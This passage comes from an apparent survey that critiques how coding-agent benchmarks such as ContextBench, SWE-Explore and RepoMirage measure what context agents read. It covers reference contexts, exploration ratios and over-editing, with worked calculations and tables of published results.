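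ContextBench's *Leaderboard* lists a file recall of 0.80 for Prometheus, while the paper reports 0.72, perhaps because the leaderboard covers a different subset. The leaderboard also lists identical F1 scores for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the file, symbol and span levels, which looks like a copying error.

### Whether a declaration shows what the agent used

ContextBench interprets evidence drop as needed code that the agent found and then failed to use, and suggests this explains why Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 fixed so few issues. But the model writes its declaration after finishing the patch, and it may omit code it relied on or correctly omit reference code its fix didn't need. Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 36 percent of the issues with an average line recall of only 31 percent. If every successful run had declared the full reference context, the average would have been at least 36 percent.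 So in some successful runs, the agent either left out code it had used or didn't need all of the reference context.

Newer models show how far the two records can diverge. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VulContextBench*, adapted the approach to security review. An agent receives a code change, decides whether it introduces a vulnerability, and cites the code that supports its conclusion. The benchmark has 111 changes, all of which did introduce one. For each change, two AI agents that knew the vulnerability and its fix proposed relevant code. A human annotator then checked every proposal and set the final line ranges. Li and colleagues scored what agents viewed and what they cited separately. These are the results by block for four of the seven models:

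| Model | Precision, viewed | Recall, viewed | Precision, declared | Recall, declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

GPT-5.5's precision is three times as high for the declared context as for the viewed context in the same runs. The viewed figures are the right ones for judging whether agents read too much. They range from 0.09 to 0.21 across all seven models, so most of the code the agents opened lay outside the reference. Li and colleagues find this unsurprising, because an agent cannot know in advance which files will matter.

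Recall falls by 37 to 73 points from viewed to declared code. Li and colleagues conclude that the models find relevant code but fail to select it for their reports. But part of the fall may occur because the reference blocks are usually whole functions, so an agent that cites only the five decisive lines of a long function gets credit for a small part of it. The verdicts don't show how much of the fall is due to poor selection. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the correct verdict in 75 percent of cases while citing 14 percent of the reference code, but a model that called every change vulnerable would have scored 100 percent.

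### How strong the sufficiency check is

Requiring only one pass in five attempts is a low bar, because a context can qualify even if GPT-5 usually fails with it. The researchers defend the rule as a test of whether a correct fix is possible at all from the marked code, which is a reasonable requirement for a reference.

A model may also pass partly from memory. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks in that benchmark, which is one of the sources for ContextBench. A model that remembers the fix can pass with incomplete context. Many fixes may also need little supporting code, as Jia and colleagues' results with GPT-5.2 suggest. So when GPT-5 passes with the full marked context, that doesn't show that the supporting code made any difference.

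Li and colleagues ran a control in which they asked GPT-5.5 to identify each vulnerability first from the code change alone and then with the reference context added. It succeeded in 27 percent of samples without the context and 75 percent with it. The 48-point gain is good evidence that the marked code matters. It doesn't show that each context is complete, since GPT-5.5 still failed in a quarter of samples. GPT-5.5 had also powered one of the two agents that proposed the reference code, which might have biased the selection towards code that helps this model. An equivalent control for ContextBench would give GPT-5 only the code that the gold patch edits, then add the rest of the marked context and measure the gain.

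### Low precision and alternative contexts

ContextBench does not claim to have found the smallest sufficient context for any task. Its second annotator removes what looks clearly redundant but does not test removing every remaining piece, so the result may not even be minimal in the weaker sense that no remaining piece can be removed. An agent's apparent precision rises when it reads unneeded code that survived the trimming, and falls when it reads useful code that the annotators left out. The paper therefore warns against treating precision as a penalty for all additional context, some of which may help.

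They did check whether the reference depends on the particular gold patch. For 82 tasks, they collected alternative patches that pass the tests, traced a context from each, and measured the overlap between contexts $G_1$ and $G_2$ with the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(G_1, G_2) = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}.$$

The average was 0.95, where 1 means identical contexts. This suggests that small variations in how a developer writes a fix have little effect on the required context. It is much weaker evidence about different kinds of fixes, because the researchers chose semantically equivalent patches, which do the same thing with different code. Two such patches will often change the same functions and rely on the same definitions. A fix in a calling function could require reading quite different code from a fix in the function it calls, and a single reference is most likely to mislead in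 such cases.

The check also uses the same tracing procedure for every patch, so it cannot detect other ways of learning the same fact. In the calendar example, the minimal context with the helper's file and the one with the test file share two of four files, a similarity of 0.5. But an annotator who traces dependencies from any equivalent patch will always reach the helper, so the measured similarity will be 1. An agent that learned about UTC from the test file would lose recall under every such patch, and under ContextBench's instructions it would also have to leave that file out of its declaration.

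## Required context inferred from successful runs and project records

Annotators who start from the gold patch record what a person needs once the search is over. Researchers can also infer required context from what agents or developers did while they were working. If several agents fixed the same bug and all of them read a certain function, that function was probably useful. If a developer answered a review comment by changing a second file, an agent that receives the same comment probably needs to open that file too. Both inferences take less work than hand annotation, but they can be wrong because agents and developers may read or change code out of habit or by coincidence.

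### Intersecting the lines that successful runs read

Zhang and colleagues based SWE-Explore, released in June 2026, on the first idea. Its 848 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual benchmark. They kept a task only if they had at least two runs from models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 whose patches passed the tests. The average task has 2.9 such runs.

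A script lists every line range that a run displayed through a file viewer, a print command or a search that gives line numbers. It discards any output that it cannot match to a specific place in the repository, then keeps the lines that every run displayed. Suppose two agents fix the calendar bug after reading these lines:

| File | First run | Second run | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter (edited) | 1–200 | 121–300 | 121–200 |
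| Event model (edited) | 51–150 | 1–100 | 51–100 |
| Helper's file | 1–60 | none | none |
| Test file | none | 1–90 | none |
| Time-zone settings | 1–40 | 1–40 | 1–40 |

The intersection has 170 lines. Together the two runs displayed 640 distinct lines, and the other 470 become "optional" context.

Both agents learned the fact about UTC, but this intersection leaves it out because one agent found it in the helper's file and the other in the test file. The intersection also wrongly includes the time-zone settings, which both agents opened and ruled out.

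A second step is meant to repair the omissions. A language model reviews optional regions that the runs visited repeatedly, or that lie next to the intersection or near the changed code. It promotes the few on which the fix seems to depend, giving a reason and exact line numbers. The helper's file might not become a candidate, since only one run read it and the fix doesn't touch it. If the model promoted both the helper's file and the test file, the reference would require both, although either is enough, and neither of the two successful runs would reach full recall.

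Finally, the researchers audit the result by hand. They check that each region exists, that it matters to the issue and was not just "frequently opened", and that a successful solution plausibly relied on it. A strict auditor might remove the time-zone settings here, although the file looks relevant to a bug about wrong hours. The paper describes these checks only for promoted regions, so it is less clear how often the auditors removed lines that every run had read.

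The boundaries of a reference can be arbitrary. One published reference, for a numerical overflow bug in a scikit-learn function, has 26 lines: lines 850 to 870 of the source file and 5 lines of a test. Eight of the systems Zhang and colleagues tested returned a region that stops at line 859, which is probably where the function ends. If so, the last 11 lines of the range are unrelated code that the successful runs happened to display. None of the eight scored above 0.58 for line recall on this task, largely because they left those lines out.

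### What explorers returned

Zhang and colleagues call a system that looks for relevant code an explorer. Each explorer names up to five regions of code in order of relevance and writes no patch. The scores therefore measure what the explorer named at the end of its search, as with ContextBench's declared context.

One of the measures is context efficiency. Write $L$ for the lines an explorer returns, $R$ for the reference lines and $O$ for the optional lines. Then

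$$\text{context efficiency} = \frac{|L \cap (R \cup O)|}{|L|}.$$

Suppose an explorer returns 100 lines for the calendar bug: 60 from the shared part of the exporter, 20 from the part of the helper's file that the first run read, and 20 from a file that neither run opened. Its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.35 (60/170), and its context efficiency is 0.80. Context efficiency gives full credit for lines that only one successful run read, even if that run read them for no good reason.

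The table below covers nine agents, all using GPT-5.4, and five other explorers. TF-IDF, like BM25, ranks code by the words it shares with the issue, and Potion ranks it by similarity of meaning. The oracle returns the reference, within the limit of five regions. The last column gives the share of issues that a separate agent fixed when it could see only the returned regions.

| Explorer | Files found | Lines found | Line precision | Context efficiency | Resolve rate (%) |
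|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.923 | 0.953 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 59.7 |
| CoSIL | 0.544 | 0.788 | 0.581 | 0.898 | 59.3 |
| Codex | 0.649 | 0.194 | 0.523 | 0.762 | 50.3 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.640 | 0.151 | 0.530 | 0.754 | 50.0 |
| Claude Code | 0.667 | 0.154 | 0.598 | 0.829 | 48.0 |
| OpenHands | 0.645 | 0.179 | 0.489 | 0.737 | 47.7 |
| OrcaLoca | 0.129 | 0.033 | 0.295 | 0.317 | 45.3 |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.280 | 0.233 | 0.680 | 0.738 | 44.7 |
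| LocAgent | 0.540 | 0.191 | 0.642 | 0.799 | 44.7 |
| AweAgent | 0.682 | 0.140 | 0.577 | 0.829 | 41.3 |
| TF-IDF | 0.140 | 0.049 | 0.117 | 0.190 | 26.0 |
| Potion | 0.088 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.100 | 23.3 |
| BM25 | 0.079 | 0.021 | 0.055 | 0.087 | 12.7 |
| Random regions | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 4.7 |

Most of the agents found a much larger share of the files than of the lines. Zhang and colleagues see this as the main weakness of current agents and call for explorers that read more broadly.

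Part of the gap probably comes from the size of the reference, which averages 1,578 lines in 4.7 regions, or roughly 340 lines per region. It is this large because every line counts as read when a run prints a whole file. An agent that names five functions can't cover that much code, however well it chooses them. CoSIL covered far more lines than the other agents, and in the scikit-learn example it did this by returning entire files.

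### The correlation with repair

To check that the scores matter for repair, Zhang and colleagues took 150 issues, hid all code outside each explorer's regions, and had a fixed agent write patches. Across explorers, context efficiency correlated with resolve rate at 0.95, the highest of the 15 measures they tried. They conclude that useful context must be relevant and compact.

That number says little about differences between good agents. The pool includes the oracle, random regions and three weak retrieval methods, and any sensible measure will separate those from each other and from the agents. The paper gives no separate correlation for the agents, but its published scores are enough to calculate one. Let $x$ be context efficiency and $y$ the resolve rate for the nine agents, with means of 0.740 and 47.9. Then

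$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}} = \frac{2.223}{\sqrt{0.2239 \times 210.98}} \approx 0.32.$$

With nine points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. The result also depends heavily on individual systems. It falls to 0.06 without CoSIL, and to −0.44 without both CoSIL and OrcaLoca. OrcaLoca's scores look odd. It found 13 percent of the files, yet almost none of its regions fell outside what successful runs had read, which suggests that it returned nothing for many tasks.

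This recalculation does not use exactly the same data as the published correlation. The published figure averages over two patching models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, while the paper labels the resolve rates in the table as coming from GPT-5.4 alone. That label may be wrong, since three of the rates, including 59.7 percent, are impossible with one attempt at each of 150 issues. The efficiency scores may also cover a larger set of issues. These differences seem minor, because the same calculation over all 14 explorers gives a correlation of 0.91, close to the published 0.95.

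These results don't show that compact context is useless, because the resolve rates of the eight agents other than CoSIL span only nine points, and with 150 issues much of that could be noise. Line recall correlates more strongly with resolve rate across the nine agents, at 0.82, but that also depends on CoSIL and drops to 0.14 without it. The validity check therefore shows that agents find more useful code than keyword search does, but not that an agent with less surplus reading will fix more bugs.

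The oracle agent, which could see only the reference, fixed 59.7 percent of the issues, even though every task had at least two successful runs. It may have failed on some of the others by chance, or because a different model had solved them, but some references probably lack code that the fix needed. ContextBench had GPT-5 attempt a fix from each reference context and sent the ones that failed back for further annotation. SWE-Explore has no such step. Zhang and colleagues describe their reference as an approximation of useful context, and acknowledge that valid solutions may rely on other evidence.

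### 460 lines or 1,578

The hand-marked reference contexts in *CONTEXTBENCH* and the references in SWE-Explore both average about four files per task, but SWE-Explore's have 1,578 lines, compared with 460 in *CONTEXTBENCH*.

Differences between the tasks probably don't explain the gap, because they should make ContextBench's references larger. ContextBench favors hard issues whose fixes spread over several files. It also has less Python than SWE-Explore (45 percent compared with 65 percent), and its Python references are its shortest, at 225 lines. If ContextBench had SWE-Explore's mix of languages, excluding PHP and Ruby, which it lacks, its average reference would fall from 460 lines to about 370.

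The figures more likely differ because the two benchmarks define needed context differently. An annotator marks the 20 lines of a function that matter, while an agent prints several hundred lines around them, and those lines stay in the reference if other successful agents printed them too. SWE-Explore's larger figure also includes some reading that helped agents find the bug, which ContextBench's method mostly leaves out. Both benchmarks draw on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, so researchers could measure each factor's contribution by comparing the references for shared tasks.

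The choice of reference greatly affects how much of an agent's reading counts as excess. An agent that reads 1,600 lines on a typical task, including every line of the reference, would have a line precision of about 0.29 if the reference were the average length in ContextBench and 0.99 if it were the average length in SWE-Explore.

### Files that developers touched next

Project records provide evidence that does not depend on what agents usually read. In Agent Retrieval Bench, released in July 2026, Qin and Xie call a file relevant if reading it would materially help an agent take the next correct step. They drew 345 examples from the histories of 25 public repositories:

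| What the agent receives | What it needs to read next | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The description of a pull request (a proposed change) and a summary of its code changes | Existing tests that the pull request also changed | 106 |
| A review comment and the file under review | Other files that the developer's first response changed | 80 |
| The output of a failing test | Source files that the fix changed | 101 |
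| One edit from a larger change | Other files that the change affected | 58 |

The labels reflect a narrower notion of need than the definition's wording suggests. All four kinds of target are files that a developer went on to change, so a file that someone had to read but not change, such as the calendar helper's file, would usually have no label. The main advance over ordinary edit locations is that the benchmark doesn't count files the agent already has, so an agent gets no credit for opening a file that a reviewer commented on.

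Some labels are also debatable. In one example from the Rust library tokio, the reviewer asks the author to test one more case, and the target is the file that implements the feature. A programmer might well write that test without opening the implementation. The example's record also lists the same file as a distractor, a plausible file that the agent doesn't need.

Qin and Xie examined logs from three agents on the 287 examples of the first three kinds. An agent using GPT-5.4-mini read about 3 files per example and never accessed a needed file in 35.2 percent of examples. Codex accessed about 6 files per example and never accessed a needed one in 27.2 percent of examples with GPT-5.4 and 29.3 percent with GPT-5.5. When the agents did access a needed file, it was typically the second or third thing they opened.

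These miss rates are far higher than on SWE-bench Verified, where repair agents opened at least one edited file in over 96 percent of runs. The agents in Agent Retrieval Bench only had to select context, so they never saw a patch fail, which might have prompted them to search further. Models were also likely trained on more material about the Verified repositories and issues. A miss in Agent Retrieval Bench does not imply a failed task, because the agents wrote no patches and some useful files are unlabeled.

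Because of that last problem, Qin and Xie report the share of context outside the reference only as a diagnostic. The 287 examples average 1.4 labeled files each. If Codex opens 6 files and finds every labeled one, about three quarters of the files it opened still lie outside the reference. The share mostly reflects how many files the agent opened and how few the researchers could label.

The labeled files also contain many irrelevant lines. Qin and Xie marked the relevant lines and found a median of 27, or 4.7 percent of the file. An agent that opens the right file and prints all of it would therefore have very low line-level precision.

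The benchmark also has 50 issues for which the reference is empty, because the cause lay outside the repository. In one, a user of the testing tool pytest reported a crash that came from a defect in Python itself. Everything an agent reads in pytest's code for this issue counts as surplus, although it may need to read some of that code to rule out a bug in pytest.

### Merging runs and labeling waste

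An intersection discards alternative routes to the same fact. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) keeps them by merging five passing runs of a task into a branching graph. Runs that begin the same way share a path until they diverge. In the calendar example, one branch would go through the helper's file and another through the test file, and an agent could follow either without penalty. Two steps count as the same if, for example, they read ranges of a file that overlap by at least 30 percent.

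The researchers applied this to 1,815 runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, scoring each run against a graph that excluded it. They labeled several kinds of waste, including blind retries, repeated cycles of actions, and "unnecessary exploration", which means inspecting files outside the paths in the graph. Unnecessary exploration occurred in 6.1 percent of passing runs and 9.6 percent of failing ones, and wasted about two steps each time.

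Agents hardly ever read too much by this measure, but it is very lenient because anything done in one of the five merged runs counts as acceptable for every other run. The graph for one Django task has 621 steps, compared with 15 for a single reference solution.

In one run on that same task, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix and the tests passed at step 43. It then took 57 more steps, all exploration, and printed an identical directory listing in each of the last five. Sahoo and colleagues say these steps had no value, and they put the run in a group of five with excessive exploration. Yet their automatic count finds an average of only 3.2 wasted steps per run in that group, or 16 across all five, so it must have missed most of the 57.

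Poor runs can also enter the reference. Sahoo and colleagues call a run a "Lucky Pass" if it passes the tests after a disorderly or incomplete process, and 30 of the 47 tasks have at least one among the runs available for merging. Rebuilding the graphs without these runs raised the share of passing runs rated as lucky from 8.3 to 9.2 percent. The change is small, but the rating depends on many things besides exploration, such as the order in which an agent edits and tests.

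### How a shared habit becomes a need

Suppose a file contributes nothing to a task, and each successful run opens it with probability $q$. If the runs are independent, all $n$ of them open it with probability $q^n$. For a file that 30 percent of runs open, this probability is 9 percent with two runs and 2.7 percent with three, so intersecting the sets of files the runs opened removes most unneeded files of this kind. For a file that 95 percent of runs open, perhaps because agents usually look at the project's README first, the probability is 90 percent with two runs and 86 percent with three, so the intersection usually includes files that agents open out of habit along with those the task requires.

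Agents are also unlikely to be independent. If the correlation between two runs' decisions to open the file is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both open it}) = q^2 + \rho\, q(1-q).$$

With $q = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the probability rises from 9 to about 20 percent. Different models make similar mistakes in other settings. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time in one collection of benchmark results and 60 percent in another, roughly double the baseline rates or more. More accurate models agreed more often. This evidence is about answers to questions, and models' reading habits might be more similar than their answers or less similar.

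In the scikit-learn example, several agents probably gathered the same unnecessary context. Six of the nine returned a region beginning at line 53 of the source file, far from the faulty function, and five of those regions ended at the same line. The reference excludes this region, so either the runs used to build the reference didn't select it or the auditors removed it. The overlap is less surprising because all six agents used GPT-5.4.

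Some evidence supports varying the agents. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) analyzed 143,209 runs and found that combinations of model and scaffold with nearly equal success can work in consistently different ways. Sahoo and colleagues tested the influence of a model's own habits by removing all of its other runs from the graphs used to score it. Seven of the eight models scored lower, but the average change was only 2 points out of 100. The test could not detect habits common to all eight models.

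Shared memory can instead make the reference too small. Agents that already know a repository can fix a bug without reading code that a newcomer would need, so that code never enters the reference. Chen and colleagues found that disguising familiar repositories made agents explore much more and lowered their success rates on SWE-bench Verified by 6 to 14 points. SWE-Explore takes many of its tasks from that benchmark, so its references may leave out necessary code that agents remember. They may also include unnecessary code that agents read out of shared habit, sometimes on the same task.

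A reference built from agents' runs can show that one agent reads more than its peers, but not that they all read too much. If training taught all of them to open the same unneeded files, the reference would include those files and each agent would look normal. Such shared habits matter most when studying whether training teaches agents to gather too much.

Human review partly solves this problem. In the security benchmark by Li and colleagues, the annotator checked even the blocks that both agents had proposed, so agreement alone did not put code in the reference. The agents already knew the vulnerability and its fix, so they had less reason to propose files useful only for the search. As with ContextBench, the resulting reference leaves out most of the search.

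## Ratios of files read to files changed and other counts of reading

Building a reference context requires expert labor or several successful runs. Some researchers do without one and compare how much an agent read with how much it changed. This comparison needs only a log of the agent's actions and its final patch, so it also works on private code and on tasks without a gold patch. It measures what the agent did, and further evidence is needed to connect that to what the task required.

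### Four counts

Let $F_{\text{touched}}$ be the number of distinct files an agent read or edited during a run, $F_{\text{patch}}$ the number of files in its final patch, $F_{\text{read}}$ the number of distinct files it read, and $N_{\text{read}}$ and $N_{\text{edit}}$ the numbers of read and edit calls. Then

$$\text{exploration ratio} = \frac{F_{\text{touched}}}{F_{\text{patch}}}, \qquad \text{read-to-edit ratio} = \frac{N_{\text{read}}}{N_{\text{edit}}}, \qquad \text{repeated-read share} = 1 - \frac{F_{\text{read}}}{N_{\text{read}}}.$$

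The last formula assumes that each call reads one file. A fourth measure is the number of steps before the first edit.

Suppose the calendar agent's log shows 3 searches, 14 reads of its 10 files, 4 edits and 2 test runs. Suppose also that 2 of the reads and both test runs came after the first edit.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration ratio | 10 / 2 | 5 |
| Read-to-edit ratio | 14 / 4 | 3.5 |
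| Repeated-read share | 1 − 10/14 | 0.29 |
| Steps before the first edit | 3 + 12 | 15 |

Researchers sometimes put the exploration ratio on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where the calendar run scores 0.70 and a run that touched only the files it changed scores 0. The ratio doesn't show how much an agent read in total. An agent that touches 20 files and changes 4 has a ratio of 5, the same as the calendar run.

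The repeated-read share can overstate rereading. If an agent prints lines 1 to 100 of a file and then lines 101 to 200, the second print counts as a repeated read even though the agent saw no line twice. ContextBench's redundancy score avoids this by comparing lines.

### What counts as a read

Counting the files an agent reads is simple when its scaffold has a dedicated tool for opening them, but many agents read through ordinary shell commands. *REPOMIRAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives explicit rules for this case. Its software classifies each command as editing, testing, searching or reading, and counts a file as accessed only if the command's output shows some of its contents. Commands that print a file, such as `cat`, `head` and `sed -n`, qualify, as do scripts that read one and searches that print matching lines. Commands such as `ls` and `find` list only names, so a file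 they list doesn't count unless the agent later looks inside it. The software counts each file once per run and ignores temporary files, generated logs, patch files, virtual-environment files and version-control data.

These choices can greatly change the result. If the calendar agent's searches had also printed one line from each of 8 files it never opened, the RepoMirage rules would give it 18 accessed files and an exploration ratio of 9, while counting only opened files would still give a ratio of 5. *IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts searches and directory listings as reads, which would raise the calendar run's read-to-edit ratio from 3.5 to 4.25.

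How reads appear in the logs also depends on the scaffold. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Claude Opus 4.7 used a dedicated read tool for 90.5 percent of its recognized reads in Claude Code, but for only 5.5 percent in a scaffold built around the command line. GPT-5.5 in Codex never used one, so counting only read-tool calls would give it zero reads. The researchers therefore wrote a parser that also interprets shell commands. On a sample of 500 actions, the parser's label for the type of action matched the consensus of six language models 82 percent of the time.

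IDE-Bench gives agents dedicated tools, but its logs seem to miss some activity. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 84 percent of the tasks on its first attempt and averaged 65.5 steps per run, but only 0.9 percent of those steps contained a successful edit. That averages less than one successful edit per run, which is too few to explain the success rate. The model probably made many of its changes through terminal commands, which Mateega and colleagues count as neither reading nor editing.

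### Exploration ratios in 14,922 runs

The largest study of the exploration ratio is *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026). They ran three Claude models in Claude Code and three Qwen models in Qwen Code on 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks, 14,922 runs in total. They sorted the ratios into five bands and called the middle one, from 0.8 to 1.25, parity, meaning that the agent touched about as many files as it changed.

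Among the runs that resolved their tasks, 9 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 34 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's touched as many files as they changed. At each of the three Qwen model sizes, about 80 percent of the resolved runs touched more than twice as many files as they changed.

These figures do not show that Qwen explores wastefully or that Opus is close to ideal. When a patch changes one file, a run is at parity only if the agent opened nothing else, and reading just two other files puts it in the top band. By SWE-Explore's averages, an agent that read exactly the reference files and changed the same files as the gold patch would have a ratio of about 3 (4.3 / 1.4), also in the top band. Parity may therefore mean that the agent guessed well or already knew the repository.

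The ratio also says little about whether a run succeeded. Shayanfar and colleagues measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. With two outcomes, pass and fail, it is

$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2 / N},$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts in each band depart from what independence would predict and $N$ is the number of runs. The table compares the exploration ratio with a measure of patch size, the number of files the agent changed divided by the number the gold patch changed.

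| Model | V, exploration ratio | V, files changed relative to gold patch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.07 | 0.31 |

The square of V is the share of variation in outcomes that the bands account for. That share is about 2 percent for Opus, which has the strongest association. V has no sign, so the figures don't show whether runs with more reading succeeded more or less often.

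Shayanfar and colleagues also compared the exploration ratio across the five benchmarks, using the 1,083 tasks that Opus resolved, and found no detectable difference. Some of these benchmarks give the agent the names and signatures of the functions it has to write, which should shorten the search. Either these hints have little effect on how many files Opus opens, or the ratio is too coarse to show the effect.

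### Reading before editing

IDE-Bench has 80 tasks in eight repositories that its creators never published, so the models could not have seen the code in training. Mateega and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task. These are the read-to-edit ratios and success rates for six of them:

| Model | Read-to-edit ratio | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.70 | 61.4 |
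| DeepSeek R1 | 2.11 | 16.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.21 | 83.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.90 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 4.63 | 72.0 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 5.29 | 9.0 |

There is no visible relationship between this ratio and how often a model succeeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 have nearly the same ratio, but one succeeds five times as often as the other.

Models that averaged at least eight tool calls before their first edit succeeded in 60.2 percent of runs, and models that averaged fewer than four succeeded in 6.9 percent. Mateega and colleagues recommend prompts that require agents to explore before they edit. That may be good advice, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The low group consists of three models, two versions of Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, which may have failed for many reasons besides hasty editing. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 9.3 calls before its first edit and succeeded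 in only 33 percent of runs. A better test would be to prompt the same model to explore more and check whether it solves more tasks.

Mateega and colleagues also label a failed run "premature editing" if the agent read fewer than three files before its first edit. 63 percent of failed runs got this label. They apply it only to failures, so it is unclear how many successful runs would also qualify. On SWE-bench Verified, most successful runs might qualify, at least for some models. In RepoMirage, GPT-5 looked inside only one file on 54 percent of the issues it resolved.

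The definition of an edit also matters here. RepoMirage counts creating a file as an edit, so an agent that writes a short script to reproduce a bug has made its first edit, even if it then reads 20 files before changing the project's code.

### Repeated reads

Rereading seems a more promising sign of waste, because the agent has already seen the material. *SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counted repeated reads while testing a way to collect runs for training other models. The system sometimes pauses an agent, tries two possible next actions from the same point, and continues with the one that makes better progress. In one condition, five earlier attempts at the same issue, which the agent never sees, help the system choose where to pause.

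Both conditions used the same model, scaffold and 300 issues, with five runs per issue. With the earlier attempts, the average number of repeated reads fell from 7.59 to 7.01 per run, and the average number of actions fell from 40.9 to 39.5. The agent also resolved the issue in slightly more runs, 345 of 1,500 compared with 329. The small drop in rereading did no visible harm, but it may not explain the better results, since the system also affected which actions the agent took.

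Models also appear to pick up reading habits from the runs they are trained on. A model trained to imitate the runs with fewer repeated reads took fewer actions and reread fewer files on new tasks than a model trained on the other runs. It resolved 65.7 percent of the issues in a multilingual benchmark, compared with 63.4 percent for the other model, although the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. Both models were trained by imitation, so the result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would make a model read more or less.

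### Higher reasoning effort

Some models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much work they put into a task. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code twice on each of 110 recent tasks at four effort levels. The table shows average counts per run for three of them. The last row is calculated from the exploring and editing rows.

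| | Low | Medium | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 31.3 | 35.5 | 54.4 |
| Exploring and reading | 14.4 | 17.8 | 27.1 |
| Editing files | 5.4 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Running formal tests | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Exploring and reading per edit | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

From low to extra high, exploring and reading rose by 88 percent and accounted for more than half of the additional actions. Formal test runs stayed roughly flat, with a confidence interval of −1.8 to 2.3 for the change. The ratio of reading to editing rose by only about 22 percent because the agent also edited more, so the ratio alone greatly understates the increase in reading.

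The paper does not report success rates by effort level, so it can't show whether the additional reading helped. The researchers argue that the extra actions were not mainly unproductive repetition, partly because the "unproductive tail" did not grow. This tail consists of the actions after the agent's last successful edit to non-test code or its last passing test, whichever came later. Irrelevant files opened before the last edit don't count toward the tail, so it is a poor measure of unneeded reading.

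The agent did check its changes more often, inspecting the modified files after its last edit in 67 percent of runs, up from 13 percent. Some of the additional reading may have come from similar care earlier in the run.

### The same fix with more to read

A one-line fix can require reading many files. Li and colleagues tested this directly in RepoMirage by rearranging the repositories behind SWE-bench Verified without changing what the programs do. They routed imports through chains of intermediate files, renamed the file containing the bug and put similar-looking decoys next to it, and moved constants into separate data files. The issues and the tests stayed the same.

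Eight models accessed an average of 4.8 files per issue in the original repositories and 13.2 in the rearranged ones. The fix was about the same size in both, so the exploration ratio would have nearly tripled.

Some of this increase was required, since an agent now had to work out which file runs, but some probably was not. The program never uses the decoys, and in the two models that Li and colleagues studied more closely, an exploring step became more likely to lead to another and less likely to lead to an edit. The average resolve rate fell from 66.8 to 49.8 percent. Required and unrequired reading raise the exploration ratio equally, so the ratio can't be used to tell them apart.

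### Unneeded edits lower the ratio

An agent can also lower its exploration ratio by changing more files. Suppose the calendar agent adds a case to the test file it had opened and renames a variable in the time-zone settings. Its patch now changes 4 files, and its ratio falls from 5 to 2.5, although it read the same material. The new test may be useful, but the renaming serves no purpose.

Agents often make additional edits. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* reports that 81.5 percent of the agents' successful patches on SWE-bench Verified changed a test file, and that the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did.

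To decide whether an edit was needed, the researchers split each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines. They restored one block at a time to its original text and reran the task's tests. If the tests failed, the block was needed. In their example, an issue asks for `parse_date("")` to return nothing instead of raising an error, and an agent's patch contains the fix, a type check, a debugging message and a renamed variable. The test fails only when the researchers undo the fix, so one block of the four is needed.

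By this standard, an average of 11 percent of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14 percent in the developers' patches. But the tests don't cover every behavior, so a second check had a language model write calls that exercise the changed code. This check also counted a block as needed if it produced the same change in behavior as the developers' patch. The unneeded share fell to 7.5 percent for agents and 3 percent for developers, so agents now had the larger share. The second check favors developers, because their patch automatically matches itself. When any change in behavior was enough to make a block needed, the unneeded share was 2.2 percent for agents and 3 percent for developers.

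These figures count blocks, and one file can contain many, so they don't show how many files an agent changed unnecessarily. Shayanfar and colleagues count files instead. Between 60 and 70 percent of the resolved Qwen runs changed more than twice as many files as the gold patch, and about 80 percent touched more than twice as many files as they changed. At least about 40 percent of the runs must therefore have done both, which means they touched more than four times as many files as the gold patch changes. The exploration ratio understates this excess because it divides by the number of files the agent changed, which is higher in larger patches. Dividing by the number of files in the gold patch would fix this, but it would bring back the problem that a gold patch is only one of several valid solutions.

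### Comparisons that remain fair

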